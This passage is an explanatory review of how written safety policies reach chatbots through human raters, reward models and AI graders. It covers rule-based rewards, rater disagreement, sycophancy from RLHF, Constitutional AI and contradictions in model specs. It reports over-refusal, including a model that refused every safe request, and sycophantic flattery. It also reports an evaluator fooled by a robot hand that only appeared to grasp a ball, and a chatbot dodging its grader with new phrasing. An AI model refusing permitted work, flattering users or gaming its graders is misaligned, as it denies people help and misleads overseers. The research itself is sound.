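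Suppose the helpfulness model gives Ben's refusal 2.0 and Ana's 1.5, and the weight on "judgmental" is −2. If the grader assigns Ben's refusal a 90% probability of being judgmental and Ana's 0%, the totals are 0.2 and 1.5, and Ana's wins. If the researchers had labeled general moral remarks as acceptable, the grader might assign Ben's 10%. His total would then be 1.8, and his refusal would win. The result still depends on someone's interpretation, but now it is the researchers' interpretation, recorded in 518 labeled responses.

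Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second was also trained on safety ratings from human raters, and the third was trained with the rule-based rewards in place of those ratings. Members of the research team judged the models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model produced each answer.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
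|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two figures, so it drops when either one is low. The human ratings produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, so its F1 was lower than that of the model with no safety training.

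According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. OpenAI acknowledged that the method suits clear rules better than subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and that moving safety checks from people to models could reduce human oversight and amplify the grading model's biases.

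### Why the comparison doesn't isolate raters' readings

The researchers traced the worst failure to a gap in the rating instructions, not to raters misreading the policy. Their first model trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. The raters had sampled four responses to each prompt and ranked them, but the instructions hadn't specified how often a safe prompt should include a bad refusal for comparison. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

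This result could have occurred even if every rater had ranked every response exactly as the policy required. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the imbalance was enough to make the chatbot refuse everything. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals, drawn from a list of about 50, to the data for safe prompts. The human-trained model in the table is the corrected one.

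The human ratings affected training only through a reward model, while the rule-based rewards were applied directly to each response during reinforcement learning. People decided which prompts the human-trained model should answer or refuse, while an automatic system decided for the rule-based one. People agreed with the system on 85% of the prompts it marked as safe to answer. The researchers wrote the rules, labeled the 518 responses and judged the final answers, so the evaluation favored whichever model best matched their own interpretation.

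An appendix has better evidence on how well raters conveyed the rule about refusals. The researchers used an automated check to count how often medium-sized models answered a request that should be refused with an ideal refusal, free of judgmental language and other faults. The rate was 93.8% for the model trained on human ratings, 76.7% for the rule-based one and 0% for the helpfulness-only one. The human ratings taught the written style very well, but these raters had detailed guidelines and months of practice with similar prompts, and they could prompt a model to write perfect refusals for them to rank first.

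That result weakens the claim that models learn raters' interpretations of a policy more than the policy itself, at least for a narrow rule. It isn't conclusive, because the automated check used the researchers' own propositions and grader. If the grader and the raters both missed remarks like Ben's, the model would appear nonjudgmental even if it made them.

### What a reward model keeps from the ratings

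A reward model doesn't copy every choice it trains on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open reward model before and after it trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic published from its early work on helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the model's score.

Before training, the reward model scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards it scored the harmless text 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the ratings moved the reward model toward the quality Anthropic wanted and away from style, although Anthropic had mostly let its raters interpret "harmless" for themselves.

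After training, the reward model gave the higher score to the response the human chose in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. In 8% of all pairs, it favored the human's choice before training but the other response afterward. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the human both times, but in only 34% of those where it disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues infer that the two models shared an idea of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differed from the raters', and that ambiguous comparisons caused part of the mismatch.

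If Ben accepted moral remarks but Ana and the other raters did not, a reward model would probably learn little from his choices, since they would be exceptions to the pattern. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers often chose differently. The reward model was small by current standards, and a larger one might have reproduced more of the raters' choices, including the careless ones.

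A developer can look for such patterns before training. *SEAL* averages over all subjects, but *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups responses by topic and finds which traits the labels reward or penalize within each group. It keeps a pattern only if the trait is rewarded in both of two separate halves of the data, or penalized in both. With a method like this, OpenAI could check whether its raters penalize moral remarks only in refusals, as the rule intends, or also in answers to people who ask for moral advice.

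### Split ratings and confident scores

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how reward models behave when raters disagree, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters preferred different responses, at least one of them more than slightly, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per pair. In about 40% of the pairs, raters disagreed about how long an answer should be. Mistakes in the responses contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In a fifth of the MultiPref pairs, the responses refused in different ways, which is also what Ana and Ben disagree about.

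Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned from combined helpfulness scores on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, it scored two responses almost as far apart when different raters strongly preferred opposite responses (1.34 points) as when the raters agreed on the better one (1.57 points). When most raters saw a tie, the average gap was 0.86 points.

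Training reward models on every individual label instead of a combined one made their scores less decisive in general, but did not help them distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. This is likely because a reward model has to score new responses from traits it has seen before, such as length or format, and those traits don't reveal which pairs people would disagree about. The worked example, in which a model trained on every rater's choice learns a small gap for the contested pair, assumes the model can fit that pair exactly.

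Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range for each response as well as an average. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred response as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one contested and one uncontested pair, it would rank the contested pair as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. That could help a developer choose pairs to send to its policy writers, although it would miss many contested pairs.

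### The same definitions, different raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test of the central claim. The study kept the written definitions fixed and varied the raters, who were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. After reading the definitions, each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

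Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They did this with seven base models, using Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

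The differences carried over into the models, but they were small. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants'. Calling the last two results "better" is questionable, because any measure of emotional awareness relies on an interpretation of it, and the groups had interpreted it differently.

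These results support the idea that different raters applying the same text can produce different models. But demographic group is only a rough proxy for how raters interpret the text. Agreement on toxicity was low within each group (alphas between 0.33 and 0.44), so every group's ratings mixed several interpretations. Two people can also share a definition of toxicity but differ in how much of it they tolerate. A study that grouped raters by how they interpreted the definition might find larger effects.

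The researchers' choices about how to collect and combine ratings made more difference than the raters' backgrounds did. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no format.

Prompting a reward model after training may not undo what it has learned. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) prompted reward models to judge from the perspective of particular demographic groups and found almost no statistically significant effects.

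### Flattery learned from ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It is a useful test case because developers generally don't want it, so a model that learns it from ratings has learned something the policy didn't call for. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. The 2026 paper suggests that a rater's momentary state can also distort preferences.

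*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a bias of this kind passes from ratings into the chatbot. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare responses that agree with it to responses that correct it. If the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer them, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

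An average of log-odds can differ from a simple count of wins, because a few strong reactions can outweigh a common mild bias. Suppose that in nine out of ten mixed pairs, 60% of raters prefer the response that agrees with the user. Each of these pairs contributes ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the tenth pair, the agreeing response is so bad that only 2% prefer it, which contributes about −3.89. The total is about −0.24, so the reward model slightly favors correction although most raters favored agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

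Training then makes the chatbot more sycophantic if agreeing responses earn higher rewards. The size of the increase also depends on *q*, how often the chatbot agreed with the false belief before training. Under mild optimization, the increase is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for a chatbot that agreed half the time and about 0.02 for one that agreed 2% of the time. Biased ratings therefore have little effect on a chatbot that already gives the right answer consistently.

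To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more candidate responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

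The reward models favored correction on most prompts, so the bias against it is far from universal. Because the experiment started from finished reward models, it confirms the second step, from reward to behavior, better than the first, from raters to reward.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. They may find the agreeing response kinder, which amounts to reading "helpful" as "supportive". Or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Clearer guidelines could fix the first problem but not the second.

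Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that if shared mistakes matter, bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, since a person who holds a false belief will tend to favor the answer that confirms it. This is relevant to user feedback, such as the thumbs-up button in a chat app. Users haven't read the guidelines, so their ratings don't reflect any interpretation of the policy. The researchers cite a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, after which OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A chatbot can therefore flatter people even if every hired rater follows the policy.

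### Other causes of the same behavior

Pretraining can affect a reward model's values even when the ratings are identical. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in a single word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

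Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models before any reward training. It also appeared in reward models they trained themselves with identical data and settings, and further training data did not readily remove it. The differences were of medium size, and single-word answers are very different from refusals. Still, a developer that switched base models could make its chatbot more or less moralizing without changing its raters or guidelines.

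The choice of training prompts also affects the model's behavior. In the Rule Based Rewards study, Mu and colleagues changed the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning while keeping the policy and the grader the same. Raising the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Raising the share of self-harm prompts to about match that of safe prompts brought the model's responses to people in distress closer to the style the policy described, with no loss on the other safety measures.

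Researchers also decide which ratings to keep. The published version of HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 pairs because its makers dropped those with high disagreement, while Zhang and colleagues used the full 12,000. A reward model trained on the published version gets few examples on which raters disagree, so it has to extrapolate to such cases from the clear ones.

The same person can label the same responses differently when the rating format changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. The annotators rated each response separately at one time and chose between the two at another. An annotator's separate ratings implied exactly the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie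 in one format, but the preference reversed in about 12% of cases. The pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that did so in the other. The instructions were deliberately vague, so annotators may have judged a response by one standard on its own and by another when comparing it with the other response.

Raters can also interpret a policy correctly but misjudge what the model did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators agreed with the designers about what grasping meant, but they sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball and appeared to be holding it. A rater who rewards a chatbot for a calculation that only looks correct makes the same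 kind of mistake, and a clearer definition of "accurate" won't prevent it.

### Separating the text from the reading

To test the claim directly, a developer would have to hold these other causes constant and change only who supplies the labels. The people who wrote the policy could label 2,000 pairs of refusals, and two separate teams from the same vendor could label the same pairs using only the written guidelines. The developer would then train one chatbot on each set of labels, with the same base model, prompts, format and training method.

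The experiment uses a second vendor team to measure how much chatbots differ by chance. If the two vendor-trained chatbots differ from each other as much as they differ from the one trained on the writers' labels, the experiment has found only noise. If they resemble each other and both differ from the writers' chatbot, the vendor's raters share a reading of the policy that the writers didn't intend, and the model has learned it. With five raters per pair and two minutes per judgment, each vendor team would need about 333 hours.

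Two more teams could show how much a reading can matter by using the same guidelines but calibrating on different readings, one on Ana's and the other on Ben's. A third team could test the effect of wording by calibrating on Ana's reading but working from a reworded policy. If its chatbot matched that of the other team that used Ana's reading, the wording would have mattered only through the reading it produced. One would expect a match when the model trains on labels alone, but not necessarily when it trains on the policy text.

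The developer should measure the result by counting moral sentences in the chatbots' refusals, including refusals on subjects the raters never saw. Asking judges whether the refusals are "judgmental" would make the test depend on the disputed interpretation again.

A cheaper experiment would repeat the Rule Based Rewards study with one change. Contractors could label the 518 responses in place of the researchers, and the developer could tune a second grader to match the contractors' labels. The later steps would stay the same, so a difference between the two chatbots would come from who had interpreted the propositions. However, the researchers tuned their grader's instructions by hand, so whoever did the tuning this time would have to do it without knowing whose labels they were matching. Otherwise, they might steer both graders toward their own reading.

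## When a model applies the policy instead of a person

A developer can avoid many of the difficulties with human raters by having a language model apply the written policy. An AI grader doesn't get tired, and it can read the whole policy for every item. But it still has to decide whether "Hurting people is wrong" counts as judgmental, and its decision will affect thousands of labels.

### How the text enters training

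Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, uses a written list of principles. One asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, then criticizes each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. After several rounds of this, Anthropic trains a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model receives two responses and a randomly chosen principle and picks the response that fits the principle better. These choices replace raters' comparisons of harmlessness, but people still supply the comparisons of helpfulness.

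Picking a principle at random matters when principles conflict. Anthropic's later list includes a principle against cruelty and another against preachy responses. The first could favor Ben's refusal, which includes a moral sentence, and the second could favor Ana's, which doesn't. If the two principles come up equally often, the reward model gets evenly split labels and learns to score the two refusals equally, though nobody at Anthropic decided that they were equally good.

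Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches a chatbot the text of the safety policy. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A grader model that also has the policy scores the results. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring examples with the policy removed from the request, so it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, the grader scores the chatbot's new answers during reinforcement learning. People write the policy, but they don't have to write or label the examples.

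Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with a long constitution that explains its reasons and relies more on judgment than on strict rules. The company said that Claude models use the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. A speaker on the OpenAI Podcast said, according to a transcript, that OpenAI never changes the Model Spec's wording just to teach its models better. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

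With all these methods, the policy text has more influence on the chatbot than it had on InstructGPT, which learned only from labels. But that influence depends on how a model interprets the text.

### Five judges and 56 rules

He et al. give an example of how much that reading can matter. They gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and put it in charge of an elevator during a deadly epidemic. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 closed the doors and kept them inside, and it gave the same answer after eight hours and after sixteen. The law doesn't specify whether imprisonment is a harm, or how it compares with the risk of infection.

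To measure such differences, the researchers took 56 of Anthropic's published principles and turned each into a rule. "Please choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom", for example, became "Your response must support and encourage freedom". Five openly available models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then the five most disputed rules on 5,000.

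They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answer "yes", the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When all five judges agree, H is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97. The average of H over the conversations measures how much the judges disagree when applying a rule.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations, and on two of them in more than 85%. Judges disagreed most on the rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and to fair treatment without discrimination, with dissent in 94% of conversations and an average entropy of 0.81. Five judges tossing coins would also disagree in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.83.

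The judges probably disagreed because they read the rule differently, not because they answered at random. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, the answer doesn't clearly recognize a right to equality, so a judge that applies the words literally will answer "no", while one that treats the rule as irrelevant may answer "yes". Even if each judge followed its own approach consistently, the panel would split almost every time. Judges disagreed about the rule that a response must "respect" freedom of thought and expression in only 21% of conversations, perhaps because a spreadsheet formula can respect a right without mentioning it.

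If this explanation is right, the study may overstate how much the judges disagree about equality itself. The study also asked whether a single response complies, whereas Anthropic's original principles compare two responses. Comparison doesn't remove the difficulty, because a grader still has to choose which of two spreadsheet formulas better supports equality.

### Telling the judges how to read

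He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement by prescribing how to interpret the rules. They adapted twelve strategies from American statutory interpretation, including a narrow one of following the ordinary meaning of the words and a broad one of following the rule's purpose. "Negative implication" means treating anything missing from a rule's list as deliberately left out. "Surplus meaning" means assuming that every word adds something, and "harmonization" means looking for a reading that makes the parts of a rule compatible.

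The table gives the average entropy for the five rules on which the judges disagreed most:

| Rule: the response must... | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
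| minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, harmonization) |
| demonstrate caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

The best strategy for each rule reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, which helps but leaves a lot of disagreement. A developer would also have to find the right strategy for each rule, because the broad reading helped most with assumptions about the user but slightly increased disagreement about human control. Surplus meaning was the safest general choice because it lowered average entropy for all five rules.

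Where the narrow and broad readings of a rule led a model to opposite verdicts, the verdict it gave without an interpretive strategy usually matched the broad one. This tendency varied by model and reversed on some rules. For instance, most models leaned toward the narrow reading of a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions. A developer that swaps one grader model for another may therefore change how it enforces a policy without changing the policy's wording.

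### Rewriting the rules

The other approach was to rewrite the rule until different ways of reading it gave the same verdict. The researchers had a single judge model apply the rule using each of the twelve strategies in turn, and they used a smaller model to propose revisions. They tried prompting the smaller model repeatedly, and also training it with a reward for reducing disagreement and a penalty for changing too much of the text.

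On 5,000 held-out conversations, the best revisions almost eliminated disagreement. One changed a duty to "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment" into a duty not to "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. For a rule about minimizing overall threats to humanity, entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.03.

The torture rule became clearer partly because it now requires less. A spreadsheet formula doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either, so every strategy gives the same answer under the revision. If a user asks for a neutral history of the Inquisition, though, the original arguably requires the chatbot to condemn torture, while the revision lets it describe what happened without condemning it.

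Seven people checked whether the revisions had kept the original meaning. Most revisions from the trained model passed, but four of the five from repeated prompting failed. One of the failures changed a rule to minimize long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". A judge can easily tell whether a response contains a rhyme, so a measure that rewards only consistency can favor such a rule.

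He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its writers intended. A developer could get all five judges to agree about refusals by telling them that only words addressed to the user can be judgmental. Entropy on Ben's sentence would then be zero, but all five judges would be wrong if the developer had meant to forbid general moral remarks too.

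The study tested one rule at a time and didn't train a chatbot on the judgments, so it can't show how much of the disagreement would remain after training. Its judges were also far less capable than the best models of 2026. Stronger models may agree more often, though a rule that doesn't specify its scope gives them little basis for agreement.

### Discretion between principles

A grader with several principles also has to decide which one takes priority when they conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the freedom to make such choices "alignment discretion" and measure how people and models use it. They distinguish three situations. If every principle that distinguishes between two responses favors the same one, there is a consensus and no discretion is needed. If the principles favor different responses, the rater must decide which principle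 matters more. If no principle favors either response, the rater's choice has no basis in the principles.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o decide which response each of 21 principles favored in response pairs from Anthropic's early harmlessness data and a Peking University safety dataset. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs.

When the principles agreed on a response, people still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. Anthropic had largely let its raters define harm for themselves, and the 21 principles come from a later project, so the raters had never seen them. The consensus also depended on GPT-4o's own reading of the principles. As a rater, GPT-4o went against that consensus less than 1% of the time, which mainly shows that it agreed with itself.

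The researchers estimated each principle's priority from how often it won conflicts with other principles, much as chess ratings are estimated from game results. In the Anthropic data, people gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness and free speech. The researchers then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from people. A score of 0% means the same order, and an unrelated order would score about 50%.

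Two reward models fine-tuned on the Anthropic comparisons scored 14% and 21%, so they had learned much of the raters' ordering. The chatbots trained with those reward models scored 71% and 44%, no closer to people than before (69% and 39%). This suggests that a chatbot can fail to learn raters' priorities even when its reward model has learned them. But the researchers measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two responses was better, and a chatbot might be poor at this task yet still write answers that reflect the raters' priorities.

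The priorities of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, used without further training, differed from people's by 35–53% on the Anthropic data and 16–25% on the Peking data. The Peking figures are less alarming because people's own priorities shifted at least as much when the question changed. When people judged only which response was more helpful or only which was safer, their priorities differed from their general preferences by 26% and 32%, respectively.

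### Looking for faults in published policies

If a policy contradicts itself, neither a person nor a model can apply it correctly. Developers used to learn about contradictions when raters asked questions, and researchers now use models to search for them.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. It compared twelve models' responses, on the theory that models disagree most where policies give the least guidance. Three AI graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec. By the graders' majority vote, all five models failed in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most with one another,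 and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

The three model graders also disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42 over 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as violations or doubtful, and the other two flagged about 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 judged it compliant because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories broke the accuracy rules. Human raters could easily split the same way, since the rules don't specify whether an omission can be inaccurate.

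The result also depends heavily on how the graders' votes are counted. In the cases where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one grader's objection was enough.

Readers should be cautious about compliance rates because they depend partly on the grader. When Zhang and colleagues changed the grader, the share of responses flagged changed by 12 points, even though the responses were identical. In 2026 OpenAI published tests in which compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. A 17-point gain on one test is probably real if the same grader judged both models, but the absolute percentages mean little without knowing how the grader applies the policy. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a similar automatic audit, in which one model writes the test questions and another judges the answers.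 People review a small subset of the questions.

Disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a faulty policy. It can also come from differences in training, and models may all resolve a real contradiction the same way. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore searched the policy text itself for contradictions. They split the Model Spec of August 18, 2026 into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs that no response could satisfy together. For each pair, the model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why the rest of the document didn't resolve the conflict.

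It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of these, a developer's program sends only a request to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one rule, the chatbot should transform text without comment, and under another, it should point out false premises. In another conflict, a user describes endangering their child and then says, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." The rules permit polite reassurance but forbid flattery. The researchers reported all five to OpenAI, which responded positively and began discussing them internally.

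Five conflicts among 405 rules is few, although the search covered only rules with the same level of authority and may have missed some. One confirmed conflict depends on how the rules are read. In it, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favor of slavery. One rule requires the chatbot to state clearly that human rights violations are wrong when it answers questions about them, and under another it should not impose an objective point of view on creative work. On a narrow reading, a request for a monologue isn't a question about slavery, so only the second rule applies.

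When the researchers used the same groups of rules but didn't require Claude Opus 5 to justify its reports, it listed 221 conflicts, and reviewers confirmed three of them. The model was good at finding passages worth a second look, but people still had to decide which of its reports were right.

### One reader or many

The best argument for AI graders is that a developer can control how they interpret the policy. A clarification posted in a chat channel reaches only some raters, but one added to a grader's instructions applies to every later label. A grader could also relabel 4,000 comparisons in an afternoon after a contradictory set of rulings, which would take a person more than three weeks. The developer can also have the grader write down its reasons each time, which is how Zhang and colleagues could trace the curriculum dispute to the word "accuracy". These explanations may not reflect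 what produced the verdict, but most human labels come with no explanation.

Being able to control how a model reads the policy also makes a mistaken reading dangerous. When 55 of 100 raters side with Ana, the reward model scores her refusal only about 0.2 higher than Ben's. If a single model grader replaces the raters and applies Ben's reading 95% of the time, Ben's refusal scores 2.9 higher. The human labels contain evidence that the rule is in dispute, but the grader's labels look like near-unanimous support for Ben's reading.

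Using several graders helps if their mistakes differ. Safety graders given no policy disagreed with one another on 10–20% of replies about drugs and weapons, so a second model would expose some ambiguities. But Buyl and colleagues found that the priorities of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were generally similar to one another and far from those of the people who labeled Anthropic's data, so a panel of such models could agree on a reading of the policy that most people would reject.

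People provide a view from outside the system, as long as they don't use a chatbot to do their tasks. An AI grader can determine whether a sentence meets a definition of "judgmental", but it can't determine from that definition whether users feel lectured. In Coyne's terms, an AI grader is best suited to extension. It can't give evidence of its own about how a community reacts, and it has no authority to settle a public controversy.

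### Human labels behind the grader

Developers still need people to check whether a grader applies the policy correctly. In OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, the researchers used 518 of their own labels for this. The evidence for the five conflicts in the Model Spec comes from two reviewers' verdicts, and seven people caught the rule about rhymes. These numbers are much smaller than the thousands of labels raters used to produce, so each human judgment now has more influence.

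A grader's overall score on a small set of gold labels can hide its errors on the cases that matter. Suppose 26 of 518 labeled responses, or 5%, contain a general moral remark. A grader that gets all 26 wrong and everything else right still scores 95%, slightly better than the average for OpenAI's largest grader.

A separate test for each disputed word would catch this. The policy's writers could label 20 refusals that contain moral remarks and require the grader to match at least 16 of their labels. A grader that agrees with them 90% of the time would pass about 96% of the time, and one that guessed by coin toss would pass less than 1% of the time. The developer could repeat the test whenever it replaced the grader or changed its instructions.

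If the question is whether users feel condemned, the labels should come from users instead of the policy's writers.

The labels also need to cover new phrases that a chatbot picks up during reinforcement learning. A chatbot that loses points for "Hurting people is wrong" may start writing "I'm sure you'd regret this later", which a grader tuned on the old refusals might accept. A person reading a sample of the new refusals could notice the new phrase and add it to the gold set.
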